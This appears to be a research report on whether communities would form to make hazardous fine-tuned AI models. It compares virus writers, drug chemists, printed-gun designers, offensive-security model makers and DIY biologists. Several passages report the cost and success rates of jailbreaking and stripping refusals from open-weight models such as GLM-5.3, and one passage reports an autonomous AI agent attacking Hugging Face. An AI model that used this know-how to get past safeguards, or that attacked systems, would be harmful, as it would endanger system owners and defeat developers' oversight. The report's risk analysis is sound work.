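*Printing Violence*, a report by the campaign group Everytown, describes an online community that tests gun designs before they are finished. Designers release early versions to other members, who can print a gun, fire it and report what broke, usually within days. A failure can injure the tester, so members have a strong reason to want accurate reports.

Everytown and GNET find extremists in this community, and GNET says it overlaps with people who call for violence against social groups and political institutions. Many other members just like guns or distrust the government. But the harmless majority did not necessarily do the most important work, since ICSR traced extremist messages to JStark, one of the most influential designers.

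His gun has reached far more people than were in the community that tested it. ICSR lists sightings of it in 12 countries, among enthusiasts, organised criminals, insurgents and terrorists. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, counted 35 cases worldwide of far-right extremists who had obtained, made or tried to make printed guns, and later raised the count to 42, according to 3D Printing Industry's *3D printed guns and far-right extremism*. The count includes failed attempts, and these extremists are presumably a tiny fraction of everyone who has printed a gun. Most of the extremists did not need to design anything.

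Police seizure figures are larger but harder to interpret. California police recovered 26 "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers, in 2015 and more than 11,000 a year by 2021. Most of those were probably built from kits of ordinary parts rather than printed, so the increase is better evidence of strong demand for untraceable guns than of the printing community's reach. Everytown says printing has become more important since American regulators restricted the kits, so the two may be substitutes for some buyers.

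### Comparing the cases with the five conditions

The scores below are rough judgements based on how each community worked at its height.

| Condition | Virus exchange | The Hive | Printed guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough demand | Partly met: few writers, more collectors | Met: thousands of members | Partly met: a committed minority |
| Cheap tools | Met: a home computer | Partly met: chemicals and equipment | Met: a consumer printer |
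| Results users can check quickly | Met: often minutes | Partly met: slower, with purity uncertain | Met: usually days |
| Tolerant host | Met, though sites often moved | Met until 2004 | Met in the United States, less so elsewhere |
| Low personal cost | Mostly met until 1999 | Not met | Varies greatly by country |
| What made up for the gaps | Status | Drugs and profit | Ideology |

The virus scene had a much smaller audience than Civitai. Virus writers wanted to impress the few people who understood the work, and status among a hundred or so rivals was enough to keep them going. The scene could last with fewer members than arguments about critical mass might suggest because each member could produce and test a complete virus alone.

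At The Hive, the drugs were valuable enough to make up for the risk of prison, because users wanted them regularly and dealers could sell them. In the printed gun community, ideology motivated a fairly small group to work for years without pay. It also made the legal risk itself attractive to people who wanted to defy gun laws.

People who make hazardous fine-tunes could also be motivated by status, profit or ideology. Status and profit would both require other people to recognise good work, which is difficult when nobody can safely test it. Ideology is the most plausible substitute. Supporters of JStark, who designed a 3D-printed gun, wanted people to have guns, so a better gun served their cause directly. But people who object on principle to refusals already have what they want once the refusals are gone, so their ideology gives them little reason to improve a model's hazardous capabilities.

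All three communities had reasonably quick feedback. Three cases can't prove that it is essential, but the other things these communities lacked had obvious substitutes. Even people motivated by status or ideology to do more work need feedback to know whether it succeeded.

These cases are also a badly biased sample. They are famous because they lasted, attracted many people or caused trouble, while a forum that drew six people and closed after a month leaves little to study. Nobody knows how many such attempts failed, so the success rate could be much lower than these cases suggest. They can show that a community may survive without one of the conditions, but they provide almost no evidence of how often that happens. Groups that stayed hidden are missing as well, which biases the sample in the other direction.

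### Why no such community is known for biological weapons

Nobody has documented a comparable public community for biological weapons. Extremists have circulated crude instructions for making toxins, and courts have convicted people who made or tried to buy ricin, a plant poison. But these people mostly acted alone or in small groups. They did not publish magazines, compete to be first or publicly correct one another's mistakes. The DIY biology movement works in the open, but for entirely different purposes.

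Low interest is probably the main reason biological weapons have not attracted a similar hobbyist community. People who wrote computer viruses could show them off without infecting anyone's computer, drug makers could use or sell what they made, and gun owners can shoot at targets. A biological weapon has no comparable everyday use, and showing one off would risk arrest.

The Hive was a forum that brought together thousands of people interested in practical chemistry, many of them willing to break the law. Some could presumably have tried to make chemical weapons. Yet the forum became known for drugs, and no comparable public community for nerve agents seems to have grown out of it. A willing host and capable members were evidently not enough to produce one. This is only a rough test, because different chemistry requires different skills and members may have discussed other subjects in private.

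Difficulty alone probably does not explain the absence of a hobbyist community around biological weapons. Hobbyists openly build small nuclear fusion devices at home, although the work is demanding and the devices use far more energy than they release. People will spend years on a hard project that interests them. If difficulty were the only obstacle to making biological weapons, there would probably be public forums where people discussed their failed attempts.

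The difficulty of the work would still limit what such people could achieve. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money, laboratories and trained scientists. A loose group of amateurs would usually have less of all three. Repeated failure would also leave members with few achievements to admire, so status would be a weaker reason to stay.

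Taboo is hard to separate from low interest, because revulsion is one reason people aren't interested. Gordon found that many virus writers did not connect what they did on a computer with the effects on real people. Nobody working on a deadly pathogen could overlook its victims so easily. But people still form groups to share child abuse imagery, so taboo probably prevents communities from forming only when few people were interested to begin with.

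The remaining possibility is that a community exists in secret. Aum Shinrikyo hid its weapons work inside a religious organisation, and a private online group could be smaller and harder to notice. The lack of evidence therefore counts for more if outsiders would probably have found such a group. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a community exists at 20%. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2% if outsiders had a 90% chance of finding an existing community, but only to about 17% if they had a 20% chance.

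These percentages are invented, but the first is probably closer to the truth for a public community and the second for a hidden one. The absence of a public community over several decades is therefore strong evidence that few people wanted to join one under the conditions of the time. Intelligence agencies may know of hidden groups they have not disclosed.

The same absence is weaker evidence about the future, because easier tools can bring in people who showed no interest before. Gordon reported that in the late 1990s, new kinds of computer virus became so easy to modify that ordinary users created variants just by experimenting. If capable models made biology much easier, they might attract similar dabblers. Low interest would keep their number small, but if difficulty has deterred more people than the example of the fusion hobbyists suggests, beginners would probably start asking in public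 about experiments that had gone wrong.

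## Offensive security: how far a community has formed

Offensive security is the work of breaking into computers with the owner's permission. Many people do it for a living, and practitioners have shared attack tools in public for decades. Few people have any use for a biological weapon. A community that fine-tuned models for cyberattacks would therefore have far more potential members than one for biological weapons, and most of the potential members of the cyberattack community could take part without intending any harm.

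### Who wants a model that will attack

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Bug hunters look for flaws in companies' software, often for the rewards those companies offer. Students learn the same skills in capture-the-flag contests, where they solve hacking puzzles and prove it by recovering a hidden piece of text.

No reliable count of all these people exists, but AI companies evidently think they are worth competing for. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialist security model more capable and more permissive in June 2026. Two months later, Z.ai released a service that scans code for flaws alongside its new model, GLM-5.3, according to an article on the site traeai.

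Defenders sometimes need a permissive model urgently. Fortune (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, carrying out "tens of thousands of automated actions" against its systems. Hugging Face's defenders turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on American models hindered their work. Investigating an attack requires giving a model much the same material as carrying one out, so a cautious model may refuse to help with either.

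OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting software flaws. A large security firm can register fairly easily, but a student or freelance bug hunter would probably find it harder, and so is more likely to use a model that anyone can download.

### Why the same model serves defence and attack

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Attackers use exploits to break into systems, but defenders write them too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. Without that proof, defenders can waste a lot of time on false alarms. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a research project in which AI-driven searches produced 759 crashes. After people checked them by hand, only nine turned out to be new flaws, about one in 84.

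Defenders have already found many software flaws with AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a closed model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). A criminal could use either list. The difference between a defender and an attacker is permission, which a model can't determine from the code.

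An earlier Z.ai model's refusals depended heavily on whether the user stated a malicious purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits with no such purpose stated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards on recent open-weight models barely interfered with its cyber tests.

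A penetration tester can often get help with an exploit from the model as the developer released it, and so can an attacker who doesn't reveal the target. This weakens one of the main reasons for making an uncensored version.

### Models with an offensive label

Some hobbyists nevertheless advertise models for attacks. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having their safeguards removed. Most of these tags don't indicate the intended use, but he found several models whose makers marketed them for offensive work. The makers had started from recent Chinese models, including GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek. One maker claimed to have tested a model by getting it to produce working ransomware, password-guessing tools and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face took down one such model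 in October.

He gave only a handful of examples, so the article doesn't establish how common they are. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that 3.6% of uncensored models listed offensive security among their uses. If the share was similar a year later, about 230 of the 6,500 would have listed it. This estimate is rough because the two counts used different search terms and the article suggests that interest in hacking models has grown.

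It matters more whether these models are better at attacking than the ones they came from. A maker who had specialised a model for this would have trained it on security material, and could say what the material was and how the model compared with the original on the same test. The claims Stokel-Walker describes don't show this kind of specialisation. A keylogger is a simple program that many coding models could write if they didn't refuse, so producing one mostly shows that a model doesn't refuse.

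The model that Hugging Face removed also looks very much like the same maker's general uncensored GLM-5.3 under a different name, though the files could still differ. The two titles were nearly identical apart from the words about offensive use. By the maker's own tests, the uncensored GLM-5.3, which is still available, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. After Anthropic removed the refusals from its own copy of GLM-5.3, that copy still refused between 2% and 12%. The two tests used different requests, but 7.5% is about what one would expect from a general uncensored model with no training in hacking.

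Weidmann makes no greater claim for his refusal-removal program. He told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more.

At least one of the examples may be different, because its maker describes it as built for offensive security from the start. Security companies and academics train models for this work, and a hobbyist can remove the refusals from one of those as easily as from a general model. The resulting model would be specialised, but the specialisation would come from the company or academics who trained it rather than from the hobbyist.

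Relabelling is an old practice in criminal markets. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe research by Lin and co-authors which found that only eight underlying services supplied 212 paid services that offered criminals unrestricted AI in 2023. Hobbyists have less to gain from a misleading label, since they mostly give their models away, but a dramatic name still attracts downloads.

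### What GLM-5.3 can do

If these models inherit their ability from the original releases, those releases determine how dangerous the models are. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in autumn 2026, and several organisations tested it.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results Anthropic published on 29 September. In the main test, models tried to build complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be chance.

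A harder test used 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects and required the model to take full control of the program. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, scored zero.

Anthropic's staff also tried the model on more realistic work. One researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model took eight hours to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. That session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

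Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied a problem particular to open-source software. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Without fine-tuning, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published fixes for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

The trade press repeated the comparison with Mythos Preview, for example in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). But CAISI had published a less alarming assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but found it clearly weaker than the best American models. On the V8 flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. On another test of exploit-building, the scores were 9.4% and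 44.4%, respectively.

Vonk attributes part of the difference to the organisations' scoring methods. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used one it had announced five months earlier, and CAISI used the best available in September, so GLM-5.3 could easily match Anthropic's choice and still be far behind CAISI's.

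Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if people thought open ones were dangerous. That is a fair reason for caution about Anthropic's framing, but CAISI, which sells no models, agreed that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

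The results still come from tests in which the model faced no opposition. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, which suggests that a whole operation is much harder for it than a single exploit.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA, a technology news site, reports that the most sensitive functions were initially open only to those partners and to verified users.

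Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with no restrictions on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

The stronger safeguards did not last, as modified versions appeared online within days. Fasano and colleagues got past the refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic permanently removed the refusals for about $4,400 in computing time and found no loss of ability on science questions. It estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

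The delay may have helped defenders more than it helped the model's safety training, since partners could spend the two weeks looking for flaws in their own software. But two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of flaws and distribute the patches. Users of Mythos Preview had a head start of over four months on the release of a comparable open model's weights.

### How far open models lag

That head start depends on the lag between closed and open models. Several groups have estimated this lag by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches.

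AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

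AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the same attack it used to test Kimi K3. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The longer gap may mean that open models are worse at sustaining a long attack, though AISI considers this evidence weaker because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

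| Assessment | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many tests. The estimates agree fairly well, given that each group chose its own tasks. But they are all based on the best open-weight models, which few hobbyists can run.

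A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 built no complete exploits for the 41 V8 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Kimi K3 did finish the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

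Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were already worried in June that such abilities were becoming so cheap.

Some commentators think trying to keep these models from criminals is pointless. According to an article in the security publication Lawfare, everyone will eventually have a model as good as Anthropic's on their own computer, and governments should concentrate on defending their networks instead. Better defences would help whichever model an attacker used. Even on this view, the lag matters because it determines how long defenders have to prepare.

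### What criminals do with AI

Tests show what a model can do for a skilled evaluator with plenty of computing power. Hughes and colleagues instead examined what people on criminal forums use AI for, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages available through the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and spanning over 15 years.

Researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption from it. Skilled members used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check for errors or look up how to write something. Unskilled members got little out of AI coding tools, because ready-made attack scripts already did what they wanted. AI had made more difference to activities that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

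Most forum members who adopted AI chose ordinary commercial products over ones built for crime. Hughes and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 160 forum threads that found the same. They also think people exaggerate the role of unrestricted chatbots as hacking tutors. Newcomers go to these forums partly for company and a sense of belonging, which they value as much as the technical knowledge.

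A fine-tuning community could also offer companionship, but perhaps not the kind of status that hackers respect. Hackers have traditionally earned status through skill and an understanding of how things work, and running an automated program on somebody else's model takes little of either.

Criminals who trained an unusually capable attack model would also have reason to keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe how the makers of criminal software moved from selling tools to renting out finished services, because services were more profitable. Criminals could likewise sell access to a model without handing over the file, so buyers couldn't improve it or pass it on.

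The study came out in March 2026, before any of the open-weight models described above, and it concentrates on ordinary forums rather than states or organised gangs. Successful criminals may also keep their methods to themselves. The study found encouraging signs that developers' safeguards were limiting harm, so a capable open-weight model without safeguards could weaken one of the constraints on criminals.

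Joshua Saxe expects a much bigger change. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task limits most cybercrime, so an AI agent that helps with only one task won't matter much. An agent that helps with all of them could, especially if criminals run it privately and no company can watch what they do. Hughes and colleagues imagined a similar extreme, in which one person could buy the equivalent of a whole criminal gang in a single package, but they found no sign of it yet.

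The disagreement is mainly about what agents will soon be able to do, and at what price. If Kimi K3's network attempts cost as much as GLM-5.2's, one success in ten would mean about $460 per completed attack, on a network with nobody defending it. Kimi K3 is a bigger model, so its attempts probably cost more. That price would be trivial to a ransomware gang expecting a large payment, but it would be a poor investment for a teenager who can download a script for free.

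Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against the most urgent warnings, but the period is short and private use is hard to trace.

### Which of the five conditions are met

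Demand is clearly strong enough for a community to form, because security work gives many people a lawful reason to want a capable model that doesn't refuse. But they have many alternatives to a hobbyist's modified version, including open-weight releases that already help with exploits and closed models they can register to use. Demand for the modified version is therefore smaller than demand for the ability itself. Security tools made up 16% of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found using uncensored models.

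The cost of the tools depends on what someone wants to do. Removing refusals from a small model costs almost nothing, and even a small group could afford the $1,200 to do it for GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files, and running the model requires data-centre hardware. People can rent that hardware by the hour, but regular use would cost far more than generating pictures on a home computer.

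Individual results are quicker to check than in biology, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Capture-the-flag contests provide puzzles that a computer can mark automatically, and CAISI built a test from 285 of them. GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, solved 71%. A volunteer could run a similar test on a fine-tuned model and publish the score.

Comparing two models takes many more attempts than checking one exploit. If a fine-tune raised GLM-5.3's success rate on the V8 flaws from 12% to 15%, a tester would need about 2,000 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $20 an attempt, roughly what Anthropic's eight-hour session would have cost, the comparison would cost about $80,000. If the fine-tune doubled the success rate to 24%, about 160 attempts with each model would be enough and would cost about $6,400. Hobbyists could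 therefore notice a big improvement, but they would struggle to build one out of many small ones. Testing on shorter puzzles would cost less, but the results would be a weaker guide to how the models perform in real attacks.

Hugging Face still hosts several of these models, so their hosting is partly secure. Stokel-Walker also spoke to Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to current methods of removing refusals, who said he felt "a bit torn" about them. According to 何, Arditi would like something between complete developer control and removing almost every restriction. A model that helped with security testing but still refused requests about weapons would suit most testers, and a host could justify keeping it.

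Most contributors risk little personally and may even benefit. A penetration tester can publish a security model under their own name and mention it in a job application. British law leaves suppliers some risk, but a person with a real security job has a good explanation, and a much better one than someone who advertises ransomware as a selling point.

Four of the conditions are therefore largely met for people who remove refusals, and the tools are cheap as long as the models are small. That helps explain why models labelled for offensive security are already public. There is much less evidence that their makers behave as a community. Hughes and colleagues mention growing groups, some of them criminal, that trade prompts and retrained language models, but they don't describe volunteers working together to make a model better at attacking. Stokel-Walker's examples show makers uploading and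 promoting models, but not strangers testing those models against the originals and contributing improvements.

### Whether the derivatives add ability

Further training can make a model better at attacking. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). If so, the doubling that Japan's institute measured came from two months of additional training, much of it practice on security tasks. The shared base is in some doubt, because eWeek gives the base model 700 billion parameters and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 only 320 billion. One figure may be wrong or refer to a different version.

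Hobbyists would find this hard to copy. Z.ai had an automated system for practice and grading, and enough hardware to train a very large model on the results. OpenAI had similar advantages when it trained gpt-oss for cyberattacks, and the resulting model still fell short of o3. A hobbyist with a rented graphics card could try the method on a model with a few billion parameters and might improve it a good deal, but it would probably still be much worse at attacking than an unmodified GLM-5.3.

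Waiting for a better model is also easier than fine-tuning an existing one. When Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, anyone who removed the new model's refusals got twice the attacking ability without doing any security training. Makers seem to have noticed this, since the maker whose model Hugging Face took down was already advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3's successor by November. As long as developers release better models every few months, a hobbyist who spends those months on a hazardous fine-tune could find it out of date by the time it is finished.

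On the available evidence, the shared derivatives refuse fewer requests than the models they were made from, but nobody has shown that they are more capable. This could change if developers stopped publishing their strongest cyber models, because hobbyists would then have to improve the ones they already had. They could ask many skilled security professionals for help, most of whom would think they were working on a defensive tool.

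## DIY biology communities and their norms

DIY biologists share their methods openly, much as security professionals share attack tools. Security professionals can do this because so much of their work is defensive. Few DIY biologists work with anything dangerous, and their written codes prohibit harmful uses. If volunteers ever fine-tuned models for laboratory work, some would probably come from the DIY biology movement, and its norms would affect what they made.

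### From garages to community labs

In 2005 Rob Carlson, a scientist who had worked with the pioneers of synthetic biology, described in *Wired* how he built a laboratory in his garage. He put the cost of getting started at $1,000, according to O'Reilly's *The biohacking landscape in Latin America*. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell launched DIYbio.org in 2008 as an online meeting place. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) describes small groups gathering in bars to extract DNA from strawberries. The recession helped hobbyists because shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment on eBay.

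People soon began moving from their kitchens to community labs, where members share equipment and volunteers teach classes. BioCurious in California and Genspace in New York both opened in 2010. Membership cost roughly $85 to $100 a month in 2013. The labs were hard to run from the start. Scientific American's *DIY Biotech Labs Undergo Makeovers* reports that three years after the first labs opened, the head of BioCurious resigned on the lab's message board, complaining of infighting.

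The movement's best-known products are cheap tools. Members designed a machine for copying DNA that cost $600, when professional ones cost more than $2,000, and put the plans online for free. Research results have been scarcer, and one Canadian organiser admitted in an interview that there was "not too much to show for it" yet.

### How large the movement is now

DIYbio.org's directory lists 64 community labs and more than 30 other groups, but it is hard to tell whether that is growth or decline. O'Reilly counted 74 spaces on the organisation's list in about 2014, while *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, gives more than 160 active groups and thousands of people. The counts probably define a group differently, and some listed groups will have stopped meeting. *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026) mentions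 that volunteers had just corrected outdated directory entries and merged duplicates.

Online activity has fallen. DIYbio.org's mailing list, which has more than 5,000 members, was the movement's main forum for about a decade, but *DIYbio Global Mailing List* says it has slowed considerably as people moved to social media and local groups. In May 2026 a member named Hans Wilms called it "mostly dead" and asked what had killed the movement. He had packed up his own lab and gone back to academia, partly because enzymes are hard to keep without a very cold freezer. Hamill (2026), in *Open Source Hardware (Case studies)*, replied that the tools, materials and space cost too much for a hobby, and that taking investors' money had ended Hamill's own open sharing. In its first ten days the discussion had three participants and 63 views, although subscribers could also read it by email.

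Randall (2026) answered that the movement "just went local" rather than dying. He co-founded a community lab in Durham, North Carolina, that has eight or nine active members. They mostly talk to one another, and he suspects some have never heard of the mailing list.

If other labs are like Randall's, the movement is healthier than it looks from its mailing list, but the labs are poorly connected to each other. People in such a small lab probably know what their labmates are working on. But they would have few people to test a shared model, and labs elsewhere might not hear about their improvements.

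### Why British labs closed

The decline is clearest in the United Kingdom. Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022 for *Make your own laboratory*. One British interviewee said the craze peaked around 2016 and 2017. A lab in Manchester later closed and one in Nottingham seems to have stopped operating. By 2022 only two British community labs, in London and Cambridge, had the regulatory notification they needed to work with genetically modified organisms.

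Organisers mostly blamed money. Rents rose, grants were scarce, and COVID-19 drove away members whose fees and unpaid work had kept the labs open. Some thought DIY biology had gone out of fashion. Overworked volunteers also left behind what members called "zombie spaces", labs that look active online but where nobody answers messages. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers on labs' social media pages.

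A competing explanation for the decline is regulation. Starting in 2014, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued a series of notification requirements for work on modified organisms. But activity seems to have kept growing for two or three years after 2014, and one organiser told Eireiner that no British policy had been a barrier. Montreal's community lab also closed its space in 2022, although Canada regulates DIY biology lightly and its officials have a good relationship with the labs.

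Eireiner interviewed only seven people in Britain, and people whom regulation had discouraged from starting a lab would have been hard to find. Even so, the evidence that high costs and a lack of volunteers held labs back is much stronger than the evidence that regulation did. British organisers had particular trouble finding trained people to teach beginners, a shortage that AI models could partly relieve.

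### The codes and how labs enforce them

The DIY biology movement had to think about safety early. In 2009 iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, stopped accepting amateur teams because of liability concerns. *About DIYbio.org* describes how members responded by organising a safety working group.

Two years later, DIYbio.org held meetings in London and San Francisco, and each produced a code of ethics. Both codes call for openness, safe practices and peaceful purposes. The European code adds modesty and accountability, while the North American code adds respect for the environment and a line praising tinkering. *Code of Ethics*, which reproduces both, calls them aspirational and says nobody has formally revised either since.

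The codes are very short. Their entire safety rule is "Adopt safe practices", and neither sets out consequences for breaking it. Not everyone accepted the codes. One complaint on diyhpl.us (2011) was that the process was too private and did not represent the online community. Even people who agreed with the codes could disagree about what they meant. In 2013 a Californian group raised nearly $500,000 to create a glowing plant and offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The code included a rule to respect the environment, but it didn't specify whether posting modified seeds to thousands of strangers was acceptable.

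Lab rules have more force because a lab can turn people away. Genspace's directors assessed each new member and project for safety, and asked outside experts when they weren't sure. The Scientist reports that the lab recruited a board of these experts in December 2011. In most labs, directors also had to approve the biological materials members brought in or took out. The labs had no facilities for handling dangerous pathogens safely, so anyone who smuggled one in would have been the person most at risk.

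People without a safety board could send questions to professionals through a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert, which DIYbio.org set up with the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Later projects included a three-day training camp in 2019 and a 250-page safety handbook for community labs in 2020.

At conferences in 2011 and 2012, FBI agents and leading DIY biologists explained their work to each other. Lab members learned whom to call about suspicious behaviour, and agents learned enough about ordinary DIY biology to recognise a false alarm. By 2013 most directors of American community labs had a contact at the FBI.

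Grushkin and colleagues argue that a community lab is a poor place for a bioterrorist to hide. They give good reasons to expect members to notice a problem, but no examples of members doing so. They also accept that a determined person could learn skills in a lab and misuse them elsewhere. Grushkin co-founded Genspace, so he had an interest in reassuring people about community labs.

Norms are harder to enforce online. In March 2020, hundreds of volunteers joined the platform Just One Giant Lab to work on COVID-19. Some talked about collecting samples, which could have brought the virus into their labs, and others quickly objected. The platform set up a biosafety board, which published 15 pages of guidelines within a month. The board could only advise, partly because its members worried about being liable for projects they approved.

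Nine of 12 project members told interviewers afterwards that they knew about the guidelines, but none mentioned using them. Eight of the nine had received small grants from the platform, which required grant applicants to agree to follow the guidelines. Late in 2020 the platform declined to support a group that had published instructions for a vaccine people could make and give themselves. The safety board was no longer active by then, but two of its members joined the discussion. The platform could not stop the group's work, although it could deny the group an audience.

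A hub for AI models is much more like this platform than like Genspace, because its staff can remove a page but nobody supervises people in person while they work.

### Who takes part

The Wilson Center's 2013 survey, which Grushkin and colleagues report, was the first attempt to find out what DIY biologists were doing. Most of its 359 respondents were American and well educated, and 19% had a doctorate or equivalent degree, but much of their work was basic. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Only 12 of 210 people had worked with organisms that needed more than minimal precautions, and most of that work involved human cells. About 26% worked at home at least some of the time, but only 8% worked exclusively at home, so nearly all did some of their work where others could see it.

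About 73% of respondents leaned towards sharing their work, and 6% preferred privacy. Three-quarters opposed more government oversight at the time, but 43% thought it might be needed later. One respondent suggested new rules if people became able to synthesise the poliovirus genome at home.

People with something to hide were unlikely to answer the survey. The survey also dates from the movement's first few years, when a third of active participants had joined within the previous six months.

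*Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) reports a newer survey from 2021 with 152 respondents. About 76% had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. In answer to another question, 21% said they worked in academia and 35% said they had previously.

DIY biologists' training makes them better than most hobbyists at spotting a model's mistakes and choosing good data for fine-tuning. Many also have scientific careers they would lose if they helped someone build a weapon.

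### People outside the labs

Someone who experiments alone at home may share a community lab's values, but nobody checks their work unless they post results online. Posting brings some scrutiny, but only of what they choose to post. Canadian DIY biologists told Eireiner about their home labs casually, while some in Britain and Germany avoided the subject.

Self-experimenters have different norms. The best known is Josiah Zayner, an American who publicly injected himself with a homemade treatment. Several Canadian interviewees brought him up unprompted to say they were nothing like him. They thought people like Zayner were too careless about their own safety and other people's. One was pleased that regulators could tell the two groups apart.

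A larger group of people buys unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that they inject in the hope of improving their health or appearance. Sellers often label them for research only, and buyers get advice on doses from Reddit and Discord. The US Food and Drug Administration sent more than 50 warning letters to sellers and pharmacies in 2024 and 2025. Most buyers are customers more than amateur scientists and have no lab director to answer to. They may care a great deal about purity, but they have little reason to know about the 2011 codes.

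Peptide users might want an uncensored language model, since a cautious one might refuse to discuss doses of an unapproved drug. They could also recommend one to each other in the groups they already use. But a model that answers these questions would be enough for them, and the danger would be mainly to themselves. Accepting that risk is very different from wanting to make a pathogen that could infect other people.

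### Amateurs who have used AI models

In the most famous recent case, Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur with no training in biology, wanted to treat his dog Rosie's cancer. Fortune (2026) reports that he used ChatGPT to make a plan and paid the University of New South Wales to sequence DNA. He then used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, to look for targets. According to POZ, a health magazine, he used the chatbot Grok to design the final version of a personalised vaccine.

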